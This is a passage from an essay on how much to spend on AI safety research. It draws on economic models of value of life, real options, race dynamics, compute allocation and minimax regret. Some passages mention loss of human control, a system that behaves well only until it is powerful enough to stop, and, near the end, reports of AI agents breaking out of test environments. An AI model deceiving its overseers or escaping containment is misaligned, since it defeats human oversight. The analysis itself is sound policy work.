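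Her estimate is rough. It treats an asteroid that could destroy one American city as if it would kill the whole population, which overstates the benefit of the spending and makes the implied value of a life too low. It also counts only ten years of protection from a technology that should last much longer, which has the opposite effect. More importantly, what a government spends is poor evidence of what it ought to spend. Chevalier notes that only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey opposed asteroid defence, and she suggests that people may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. She also points out that other countries benefit from a deflected asteroid without paying for it. Safety research also benefits those who don't pay for it, and a company captures even less of the benefit than a country does. Jones calculates what a society should pay, so the imaginary board could accept the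 whole calculation and still refuse the $50 million.

### What the world spends now

Nobody has a complete count of safety spending. The best recent figures cover philanthropy. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest from mid-2026, estimates how much each of the main grantmakers gives. Its estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

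These totals leave out spending by governments and by AI companies on their own safety teams. They count some money twice, because some of the listed funders give to one another. Several entries for 2026 are extrapolations. For example, the bulletin's author doubled the amount that Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, had moved by June. The total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose work on AI risk also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people, so not all of that money is safety spending in the narrow sense.

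Company spending is harder to estimate. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that investment in them looks negligible next to spending on making systems more powerful. Goldman Sachs puts that larger sum at about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States.

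Jones's minimum of 1% of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, over 170 times the grants expected worldwide in 2026. Even if companies and governments together spend ten times as much as the grantmakers, the total would be about $20 billion, or 0.06% of US GDP. His baseline of 15.8% would be about $4.9 trillion a year, more than eight times all US investment in AI. Jones ends his August slides more modestly, suggesting that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify.

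Spending on this scale has precedents. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggests climate change as another comparison in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, and puts US spending on it at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. But climate spending can go to solar panels and sea walls, while safety research needs people who know how to do it. At $500,000 a researcher, $310 billion would employ 620,000 people. Growiec and Prettner cite a count of about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. The number has surely grown since then, but no field could absorb that much money in a few years without each dollar achieving much less.

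### Whether the first dollars work

Actual spending is far below Jones's figures, and the world is not choosing between spending nothing and spending 15.8% of GDP. It is therefore more useful to ask what the next billion dollars would achieve than what a whole year's GDP would.

Jones's two calculations lead to opposite conclusions about whether a very small risk justifies any spending. His full model assumes that the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the thousandth, so the corrected model has a level of risk below which the best budget is zero. The 1.8% example assumes that every 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by a fixed percentage. If this holds even for very small budgets, the first dollars are extremely effective, and some spending is worthwhile however small the risk is. Spreading the cost over ten years cuts the 1.8% to about 0.18% of income a year, which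 is still $56 billion annually for the United States. Researchers usually try the most promising ideas first, so the early money probably achieves more than the full model assumes, but neither calculation provides evidence of how much more.

A modest budget does not need to reduce the risk by much to be justified. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a 1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $34 trillion. Grants of $1.8 billion are then worth their cost if they remove one part in 19,000 of the risk, which would lower it from 1% to about 0.99995%. Jones assumes in his baseline that the first $1.8 billion removes about one part in 50,000, so the grants would need to be about 2.6 times as effective as he assumes. If the risk is only 0.01%, they would need to remove one part in 190. The hedge argument is stronger for a modest budget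 than for spending several per cent of GDP, because it holds for a much wider range of risks.

The weakness is that nobody could measure such a small change. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold), an online post about Jones's paper, asked how much risk reduction each dollar buys. He added that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Jones's model doesn't answer the reader's question because Jones assumes a value for the effectiveness of spending. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, is more pessimistic. He writes in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, which he thinks will not happen because AI is too valuable.

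Gans offers no evidence that research cannot help, and "only" is a strong claim when the target is one part in 19,000. But if he is right, the main cost of safety is the benefit lost by slowing progress, which research budgets don't include. Lashkari makes the related point that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops, so a model that treats safety spending as a separate purchase may leave out much of its cost. In Jones's model, people also commit to one level of spending at the start, so the model gives no value to waiting for better evidence.

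A funder therefore has to look for evidence on a smaller scale, such as whether a method catches failures that ordinary testing misses, and then judge whether those failures could lead to a catastrophe. A programme that passes may still be a poor use of money if another saves lives for $1 million each instead of $10 million. Because the required benefit is so small, an equally small harm would cancel it, so the funder also needs some reason to think the work is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it.

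## Does uncertainty favour spending now or waiting?

In Jones's model, people commit to a level of safety spending at the start. The imaginary board could instead keep the $50 million for now, watch how AI develops and decide in a year or two. If a director admits that nobody knows the size of the risk, others can easily reply that the board should wait, because the company may know more by then. Economists analyse such decisions as real options, where a real option is the right, but not the duty, to take a costly action later, once more is known. A board that spends the money today gives up that right.

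### When waiting has value

The theory began with irreversible land development, which Arrow and Fisher studied in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Suppose that flooding a valley for a reservoir is worth $100 million, and that leaving it wild is equally likely to prove worth $20 million or $160 million. People will learn which next year. The wild valley is worth $90 million on average, so a planner who compares averages floods it now. A planner who waits will flood it only if the wild valley proves to be worth $20 million, and so gets either $100 million or $160 million, which is $130 million on average. The chance to decide later is therefore worth $30 million, and waiting is right if a year's delay costs less than that.

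Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If A and B are the values of the two choices and E stands for an average over everything that might happen, then

> option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The first term is what people get on average if they learn the facts and then pick the better choice, and the second is what they get on average if they pick the choice with the better average without learning the facts. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

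Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Their standard example is a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs $2,000 to build and the widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now earns an average of $200 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises earns an average of about $591 in today's money. The company should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

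Fisher proved that the land problem and the factory problem are mathematically equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, later distinguished the value of learning for somebody who has already decided to wait from the net value of waiting. The board needs the net value because delay also has drawbacks.

Waiting is only worthwhile if the board learns something by it. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A board that just watches and waits would learn very little from a single year without a disaster. Even if there were none by the end of 2030, that would be only weak evidence for a sceptic's 1% estimate over the director's 10%. The board would learn more from safety research and tests of what new systems can do, but both need funding.

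The case for keeping options open also doesn't always hold for choices that are not all-or-nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, but holds when keeping more flexibility makes information more useful.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

The valley and the factory have opposite implications for the board. If releasing a powerful AI system is like flooding a valley, the company should delay the release until it knows more, but if safety research is like building a factory, it should delay the research. Pindyck found the same conflict in climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which favours cutting emissions early, but nobody can get back the money spent on cutting them, which favours waiting.

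In the example that Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, uses to compare these forces, a society chooses whether to cut emissions now and again in 40 years. Each cut costs 6% of GDP and reduces emissions from 10 units to 2. There is a 50% chance that carbon dioxide turns out to be harmless. In 40 years people will know, and they will cut emissions then only if it is harmful. The right choice now depends on how much of today's carbon dioxide is still in the air by that time:

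| | Half has dispersed | None has dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a cut now | 11.5% of GDP | 16% of GDP |
| Expected loss with a cut now | 7% of GDP | 8.5% of GDP |
| Benefit of cutting now | 4.5% of GDP | 7.5% of GDP |
| Cost of cutting now | 6% of GDP | 6% of GDP |
| Better choice | Wait | Cut now |

The uncertainty is the same in both columns. When Pindyck raises the cost to 8% of GDP in the second case, the two forces roughly balance. He declines to say which force is stronger for the real climate, because too little is known about it.

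Pindyck also argues that uncertainty raises the value of early action if damage grows faster than its cause. In another of his illustrations, 2°C of warming costs 4% of GDP and 8°C costs 40%. A 25% chance of 8°C and a 75% chance of no warming would therefore cost 10% of GDP on average, although the average warming is still 2°C. He calls the benefit of avoiding such gambles insurance value, but he acknowledges a "Catch-22" because the uncertainty that creates this value also prevents anyone from measuring it.

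The same reasoning can apply to uncertainty about how severe an AI disaster would be, but not to uncertainty about how likely one is. If 1% and 19% are equally plausible estimates, the expected loss is the same as for a firm 10%, so a director cannot claim that the research is worth more simply because the experts disagree about the probability.

For the board, the sunk cost is at most $50 million and the possible harm is billions, some of it permanent. That difference alone doesn't justify acting now, because the company would lose nothing by waiting if it could prevent just as much harm by starting later.

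### Why lead time matters most

Suppose a bad state of the world costs 100 and has probability p. A safety programme costs 1. If it begins now, it halves the harm, so acting now is worth 50p − 1. If it begins only after people know that the bad state is coming, it removes just a tenth of the harm. The programme then costs 1 only in the bad state, so waiting is worth p × (10 − 1), or 9p. Acting now is better when

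> 50p − 1 > 9p, which means p > 1/41, or about 2.4%

If waiting were impossible, the programme would be worth its cost above 2%. The option to wait raises the break-even probability, but only slightly, because a late start achieves so little. The result changes a great deal if a late start works better:

| Harm that a late start prevents | Chance of the bad state above which acting now is better |
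|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4% |
| 25 | 3.8% |
| 40 | 9.1% |
| 45 | 16.7% |
| 50, the same as an early start | Waiting is better at every probability below 100% |

Lead time matters more than uncertainty alone in deciding whether to spend now or wait. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about when to spend, and they can also reach the same conclusion from widely different estimates.

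The break-even probability of 2.5% for the director's first draft ignored the option to wait. If the company would get a warning, and a late programme would remove 2% of the risk instead of the 10% that an early one removes, the break-even probability rises to 3%. If a late programme would remove 8% of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 11%. In that case, even a board that fully accepted the director's forecast should wait, since waiting would be worth $155 million and spending now would be worth $150 million. Both of the director's drafts need to cover how well a late start would work, which neither does now.

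These calculations overstate the value of waiting, because in them people always recognise the bad state in time. If half of all disasters instead strike without warning, somebody who waits can expect only 24.5p, even if a late programme works as well as an early one. Acting now is then better when p is above 3.9%.

Lead time is also easier to investigate than the chance of a catastrophe. A company can find out how long it takes to hire a safety team, how long a new method takes to get from a paper into a product, and how much computing power its tests need.

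### Research that creates options

The board does not have to choose between the whole programme and nothing. It could pay for a small team now, so that a later programme would work better. Say this team costs 0.2 in the units of the example, and that with its help a late start prevents 40 of the harm instead of 10. The three choices are then worth

> full programme now: 50p − 1
>
> small team now, full programme if needed: 39p − 0.2
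>
> wait: 9p

The small team is the best choice for any probability between about 0.7% and 7.3%. At 3%, it is worth 0.97, compared with 0.5 for the full programme and 0.27 for waiting. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a little early work makes a late start much more effective. Training researchers, building tests and learning how to inspect a system's internal workings could all have that effect. Such work creates a real option, and it suits a hedge argument better than a large programme does because it remains the best choice across a wide range of probabilities.

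Slowing deployment keeps an existing option open, whereas research creates a new one. A company that holds back a system can still release it next year, but it cannot take back the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once it has published them, which is the problem of the valley. Keeping the option means going a year without the system's benefits and possibly losing a lead over rivals. A company can also fund research while releasing products at full speed, or delay a release and learn nothing in the meantime.

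How much people learn by waiting depends on where the knowledge comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anybody develops the land. If people learn about a technology's dangers only by using it, delaying its use also delays what they learn.

Two economic models of AI regulation, both summarised by the economist Li Gan in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), differ on how uncertainty should affect the pace of adoption. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about a technology's risks over time, while Joshua Gans (2025) finds that learning from adoption itself generally favours faster adoption.

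Both positions can be right, but about different harms. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident once in every 10,000 uses. A trial of 1,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while 30,000 uses have a 95% chance. Wider adoption reveals the problem sooner, but 30,000 uses would cause about three accidents. That may be acceptable when the accident is a faulty medical summary that a doctor can correct. It is not an acceptable way to learn about a disaster that nobody survives, or about a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop. For those dangers, the knowledge has to come from research and from tests in which a failure does little harm.

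### Why rivals may refuse to wait

A company can give up its option to wait because it expects a rival to go first. In the standard theory, a large enough possible loss makes people cautious. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails when everyone shares the loss. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any intellectual work that people can. The player who deploys first is the leader, and their payoffs are

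> leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
>
> follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player and I the cost of deploying. S is the follower's share of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The catastrophe term (1 − π)D is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. A player deploys if (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is.

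With V = 10, π = 80%, D = 100, I = 1 and S = 0, the leader expects to lose 13 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each player wants to lead. If neither deployed, neither would lose anything. A worse catastrophe does not slow the race, because raising D to 1,000 changes the expected losses to 193 and 200 and leaves the gap between them at 7. It does widen what Tan calls the "suicide region", the values of V at which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region runs from 1.25 to about 26 when D is 100, and from 1.25 to about 251 when D is 1,000.

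Players who trust themselves more than their rivals have an even stronger reason to race. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, its expected loss from catastrophe is 20 if it leads and 30 if the rival does. It would deploy even an AI worth nothing to stop the rival from deploying first. In this version of the model, players race faster when they fear catastrophe more.

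The result assumes that if one player holds back, the other will certainly deploy, with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the rival will deploy with probability r and that otherwise nobody does. The follower's expected loss in the example is then 20r, so a player should deploy only if r is above 65%. The size of the catastrophe matters again, because restraint might now prevent it. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which two rivals can keep to an agreement when the expected cost of an AI catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. That model describes players who have not started racing, while Tan's describes the final decision in a race. Tan accepts that a player could wait if reliable monitoring showed that the rival was far from able to deploy. Once the rival came close, the same monitoring could set off a rush to deploy.

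Tan also considers two ways to change the payoffs. Under the first, the leader pays a deposit before deploying and loses it if the system has no independent safety certificate. To eliminate the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from the global catastrophe. Tan concedes that this is impossible, though a smaller deposit would help. Under the second, the winner shares the prize. The follower would need about 49% of it in the example, and the necessary share approaches half for an extreme catastrophe.

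There is still a case for safety research in a race. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out when a company decides whether to go first, but not when it decides how safe to make its own system. In the example, raising the chance of safety by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (10 + 100), or 1.1, to the leader. Research that does not slow the company down is still worth funding even when delay seems too dangerous. Research that takes computing power away from the race is harder to fund.

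### Pacing AI when nobody knows how well research works

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines research and delay together. In the paper, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later system. A regulator wants to limit the danger in any month, and also to limit delay so that a rival cannot overtake the company. The regulator must set the rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

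The numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Going from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that humans lose control. The group also judged that strict regulation could lower the risk to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates from it that a month of safety research at the usual effort, 5% of computing power, removes 8.3% of all later danger. This figure is very optimistic for something nobody has measured, and it affects every result below.

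The regulator in the scenario caps the danger at about 5% a month across three companies and allows a delay of 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be 57 times too dangerous. Even if the company put all its computing power into safety research, it would need 17.2 months to gain enough knowledge. It has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's estimate, the company cannot gain the knowledge in time, so no policy can meet both the danger cap and the delay limit.

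A policy that does keep both works only if research is at least 69% as productive as estimated. The company spends the first 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, then develops AI at the original pace. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year AI development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can stay in safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If a regulator can be sure that research is as productive as estimated, the policy of this type with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers lose 4.1%.

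Gan's model also tests a common argument for waiting, that early safety research is wasted because the dangerous systems don't exist yet. The company pauses development for 12 months and moves the freed computing power to safety research. The only question is when the pause should begin:

| Productivity of safety research as AI improves | Early knowledge that still works on the final system | Best month to begin | Risk if the pause begins at once | Risk if it begins in the best month |
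|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Stays the same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, starting immediately achieves more than nine-tenths of the possible reduction in risk. Research that starts early protects people during more of the dangerous period, which usually outweighs the benefit of waiting to study more advanced systems. The model assumes that at least half of the early knowledge stays useful. If almost none did, the case for starting early would be much weaker.

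Slowing down without learning can be harmful. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with dangerous systems. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the early systems are fairly safe and the company later has more computing power, so it passes through the dangerous stages faster. Gan notes that this benefit could disappear if very rapid progress is itself more dangerous.

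Gan's paper on allocating computing power uses the same scenario but fixes the amount customers can lose at about two months' worth of service. Raising safety research from 5% to a constant 14.8% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the research early lowers it to 51% for the same loss to customers. The early plan starts safety research at more than a third of computing power and reduces it to 5% by the halfway point in capability. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, this plan lowers it to 14%.

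Extra computing power for safety could come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays better products, but the delay is short if that research already uses most of the company's computing power. In Gan's model, taking it from research costs less than taking it from customers once research uses more than 64% of the company's computing power. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so the research share could be above or below 64%.

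The paper also measures how much a planner loses by committing before knowing how safety research works. Gan compares 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, how well knowledge carries over to stronger systems and whether the danger continues after the 18 months. In ten of them, safety research does not make AI more capable, and a fixed plan chosen in advance comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed plan for someone who knows which possibility is true. In the other three, safety research also speeds up AI, and a plan chosen without knowing this can do 5.9 points worse.

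Research productivity matters less here than in the paper on risk ceilings, where it determines whether a policy is possible at all, because the two papers address different problems. A regulator who promises to keep danger below a fixed level has to know how well research works. A company that has already set aside a budget and wants to use it well can mostly do without that knowledge. The imaginary board is in between. It could plan a $50 million programme without knowing exactly how productive the research will be, but whether to set aside the money still depends on the research working at all.

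## What can be decided without any probability?

A board member who won't assign a probability to disaster still has to vote on the $50 million. Economists have rules for choosing without probabilities, and Charles Manski of Northwestern University applies them to public policy. He begins by objecting that experts claim to know more than they do.

### Certainty that nobody can justify

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for firm predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2026) finds it on both sides of the American climate debate. In July 2025 the Department of Energy released a report by five scientists who doubt that warming calls for aggressive policies. In September the National Academies released a report that reaffirmed the danger and cited no research by such sceptics. Manski calls these contradictory predictions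 "dueling certitudes". He also warns of "wishful extrapolation", especially in forecasts of climate tipping points, which have no historical precedent. An AI catastrophe also has no historical precedent.

Experts have reasons to sound certain. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman telling him in 1988 that clients need a single number, not a range. Manski would rather report whatever range believable assumptions support. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that strong assumptions provoke disputes and that conclusions based on weak ones can win wide agreement. The hedge argument has the same appeal, since people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 20% can agree that it lies somewhere in that range.

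Manski does, however, criticise the National Academies report for concluding that emissions cause harm without estimating how much, or what it would cost to reduce them. He gives the Department of Energy report some credit for trying to work out when strict controls are worth their cost. That report found no controls justified if doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by less than 2°C, and a much stronger case for immediate action above 4.5°C. By this standard, someone who argues for safety spending as a hedge has to state a range of possible harms and the cost of reducing them.

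Northwestern University's Earth Day news release, *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026), presents Manski's approach as a kind of insurance. In it, he says that if people could predict the future with certainty, "there would be no market for insurance". Uncertainty is indeed a reason to insure, but it doesn't determine how much cover to buy. The release also describes his approach as minimising worst-case scenarios, although his paper calls planning for the worst case extremely conservative. Manski prefers a rule called minimax regret.

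### Three ways to choose

Suppose a full safety programme costs 2 and, if the danger is real, removes a harm of 10. A smaller programme, which is a share z of the full one, costs 2z and removes 10z of the harm. The board could choose z in three ways:

- **Expected loss:** pick the z whose average loss, weighted by probability, is smallest.
- **Worst-case choice:** pick the z whose largest possible loss is smallest.
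- **Minimax regret:** pick the z whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what an action costs and what the best action in hindsight would have cost.

| Share of the programme | Loss if no danger | Loss if danger | Regret if no danger | Regret if danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

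If the danger has probability p, the expected loss is 2z + 10p(1 − z). The full programme minimises it if p is above the break-even probability of 20%, and spending nothing minimises it if p is below that. Minimising the worst-case loss means choosing the full programme whatever p is, because that limits the loss to 2.

Minimax regret gives an answer in between. If there is no danger, the board regrets the 2z it spent. If there is danger, it regrets 8(1 − z), because each part of the programme it left out would have saved 10 for every 2 spent. Raising z increases one regret and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

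> 2z = 8(1 − z), so z = 0.8

Manski shows in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) that when either of two options could prove better, minimizing maximum regret always leads to a mixture of the two, while choosing by the worst case does so only sometimes and maximizing expected value almost never does.

With a harm of 100 instead of 10, the two regrets are equal at z = 0.98. In general, they are equal at z = 1 − cost/harm, so the size of the harm still matters, but less and less as it grows.

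The rule also applies to the director's second draft, in which the $50 million programme is worth $5 million at the mild end of the range and $4 billion at the grim end. If the board funds a share z of the programme, its regret is $45 million × z at the mild end and $3,950 million × (1 − z) at the grim end. The two regrets are equal when z is 98.9%, which means funding of about $49.4 million. So a board member who refuses to say how likely each end is can still approve almost the whole request.

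### What the regret rule leaves out

Minimax regret does not depend on how likely each case is. With a harm of 100, the answer is 0.98 whether the chance of danger is one in ten or one in a billion, as long as the board considers the danger possible. For people who know something about the probabilities, Manski's *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) suggests a middle route, minimising the largest average regret.

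One way to do this is to compare each level of funding z with the best choice for every plausible probability. Suppose the harm is 10 and the board considers any probability from 1% to 30% plausible. At 1%, the board does worse by 1.9z on average than if it spent nothing. At 30%, it does worse by 1 − z on average than if it funded the full programme. The larger of these two losses is smallest at z = 0.34. If the board were sure that the probability was below 20%, the best z would be zero. This version suits a board better because it uses what the members know without making them agree on one number.

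Critics also object that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that an option nobody takes should not affect the choice among the others. Suppose the company could also rush out a product that gains 6 if there is no danger and loses 100 if there is. The board would still reject the product under the regret rule. But in the case without danger, the missed gain adds 6 to the regret of every safety budget, so the best z falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

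In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski replies that breaking the principle should be judged by its effect on people's welfare, and he does not think the violation itself is a sound reason to dismiss the rule. This is a fair defence for a single planner who has considered every option, but it is less reassuring for a board, because whoever draws up the list of options can change the resulting budget.

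The example also assumes that half the money removes half the harm. If the first dollars do the most good, so that a share z of the programme removes a fraction √z of the harm, the answer falls from 0.8 to 0.64.

A harder problem is that all three rules need a list of what might happen. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, use "ignorance" for cases in which people cannot identify the possible outcomes. They argue that financial markets involve little ignorance, because the Dow Jones may crash but "will not turn purple". Advanced AI may well cause harms that nobody has thought of, and a board that uses minimax regret gives those harms no weight.

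### When the worst case has no limit

The regret rule also needs a largest possible harm. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman uses expected values, but his "dismal theorem" implies that without such a limit, society might pay almost anything to avoid a catastrophe.

Suppose people's future income follows a bell curve, measured in percentage changes. If they know how wide the curve is, extreme losses are so rare that they add little to the expected harm. In practice they have to estimate the width from limited data, and allowing for errors in that estimate gives the curve a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss becomes more severe. An extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer, and its value rises faster than the probability falls. When Weitzman multiplies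 the two and adds up the results, the total has no limit. More data makes the tail thinner, but the total remains infinite.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid death. In his example, a catastrophe that ends all life has a 0.5% chance, and survival is worth 1,000 times a person's consumption. People with a risk aversion of 2 would then give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If survival is worth 100 times consumption, which is Weitzman's rough figure for an individual life, the same equations give 33%. A government that accepted his theory would still have to choose between these two values of survival, and neither leads to a realistic budget.

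Weitzman's list of other possible catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems", although he considered climate change more worrying, partly on intuition.

The economist William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) sets out several objections. One is that Weitzman's assumptions, without a floor on consumption, would justify spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit Earth. Another is that the theorem does not compare policies. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect the budget, however terrible an impact would be.

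Nordhaus also used evidence to limit the tail. He calculated from ice cores that doubling carbon dioxide is very unlikely to warm the planet by more than about 12°C. He then examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large falls were common, but the very largest were too rare for the theorem to hold unless people are much more averse to risk than most studies find.

This evidence does not help much with AI, because nobody has anything like an ice core for it and no country in the data suffered extinction. His point that a budget should depend on what the money can prevent still applies.

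Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agreed that nobody would pay an unlimited amount. But he argued that any finite answer depends heavily on how economists cut off the tail, and that they have little basis for choosing a method. He concluded that fat tails clearly favour stronger climate policy but do not show how much stronger. He compared the dispute to two equally credible advisers who disagree about whether a house needs fire insurance. The owner has good reason to buy some protection rather than toss a coin, because wrongly going without insurance could cost far more than buying it unnecessarily.

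Nordhaus suggests a test that is more useful for setting a budget. A city deciding how far from a fault line to allow building could plan first for earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, then once in 1,000 years, and so on. If the safe distance levels off, planners can ignore the rarest earthquakes, but if it keeps growing, there is no best distance. In the safety programme example, harms of 10, 100 and 1,000 lead to budgets of 1.6, 1.96 and 1.996 under minimax regret. The budget levels off because the programme can never cost more than 2. A board can therefore size a capped programme without knowing how bad the worst case is, but it needs another reason for choosing the cap.

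### Limits that change with the evidence

Governments can also reduce the danger by limiting how fast companies expand AI. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator doesn't know what a company has learned or exactly what it wants. In their model, the company learns about a technology by using it more widely and by waiting, but it cannot reverse an expansion. The company gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is harmful.

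Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guarantee. The regulator caps the scale of the technology at each date, lets the company do as it likes below the cap, and adjusts later caps as evidence arrives.

A one-step example with invented figures shows why this works. Society gains 10 from expansion if the technology is safe and loses 30 if not, while the company gains 10 or loses 10. A regulator who sees a 20% chance of harm allows the expansion, because society gains 2 on average. If the company privately learns that the chance of harm is above 50%, it will stop on its own, which spares society a large expected loss. Society therefore gains at least 2 on average, whatever the company knows.

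If the regulator instead puts the chance of harm at 30%, society would lose 2 on average, so the cap should be zero even though the company would want to proceed. The regulator therefore still needs a probability of harm to set the cap. The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be. They also model a single company, so their result does not show what to do about a race between companies.

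Their result does support reviewing a limit regularly instead of fixing it in advance. Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon later, provided the number of possible technology levels is finite. It remains the best policy when waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

### Choosing the size of a hedge

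For the director's programme, the answer under minimax regret depends on the most that the research could plausibly be worth. If it is worth $5 million at the mild end, the results are:

| Value of the research at the grim end | Share of the $50 million to fund | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million or less | 0% | $0 |
| $95 million | 50% | $25 million |
| $455 million | 90% | $45 million |
| $4 billion | 98.9% | $49.4 million |

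The board members only have to agree that the research could plausibly be worth several hundred million dollars, even if they disagree about whether a disaster could cost $50 billion or $200 billion.

But the rule is a poor guide to how large a programme the director should propose. If the director instead asked for $500 million to remove a fifth of the risk, the research would be worth between $10 million and $8 billion, and the board would fund 94% of the request, or about $469 million. A board that used the rule for every request would approve almost anything with a bad enough worst case.

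It is better to set the cap by first deciding how much the board could afford to waste if the danger turns out to be small, and then checking whether that sum would be worth spending over a reasonable part of the range. The director's cap could serve this purpose if the draft explained why the company can afford to lose that much and no more.

The board would still have to judge which dangers are plausible enough to count, how much of the harm the research could prevent and what else the money could do. Under minimax regret, the share it should fund falls only from 98.9% to 98.8% if it accepts that the research might achieve nothing, but to 49% if it accepts that the research might instead increase the risk at the pessimistic end by a tenth.

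## Is the direction of the risk really known?

The regret rule gives a much smaller budget if the research might make a disaster more likely. People who argue for safety spending as a hedge usually leave out this possibility. They assume that the direction of the danger is clear and only its size is in doubt. This assumption combines the claim that more capable AI adds danger with the claim that a given kind of spending reduces it.

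### Does more capable AI add danger?

Gan gives the usual argument for the first claim, which is that stronger models are more likely to develop aims nobody intended and are better at escaping human control. The second part is hard to dispute, since a model that cannot write working code cannot break out of a test environment. Agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google have recently broken out of test environments, according to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

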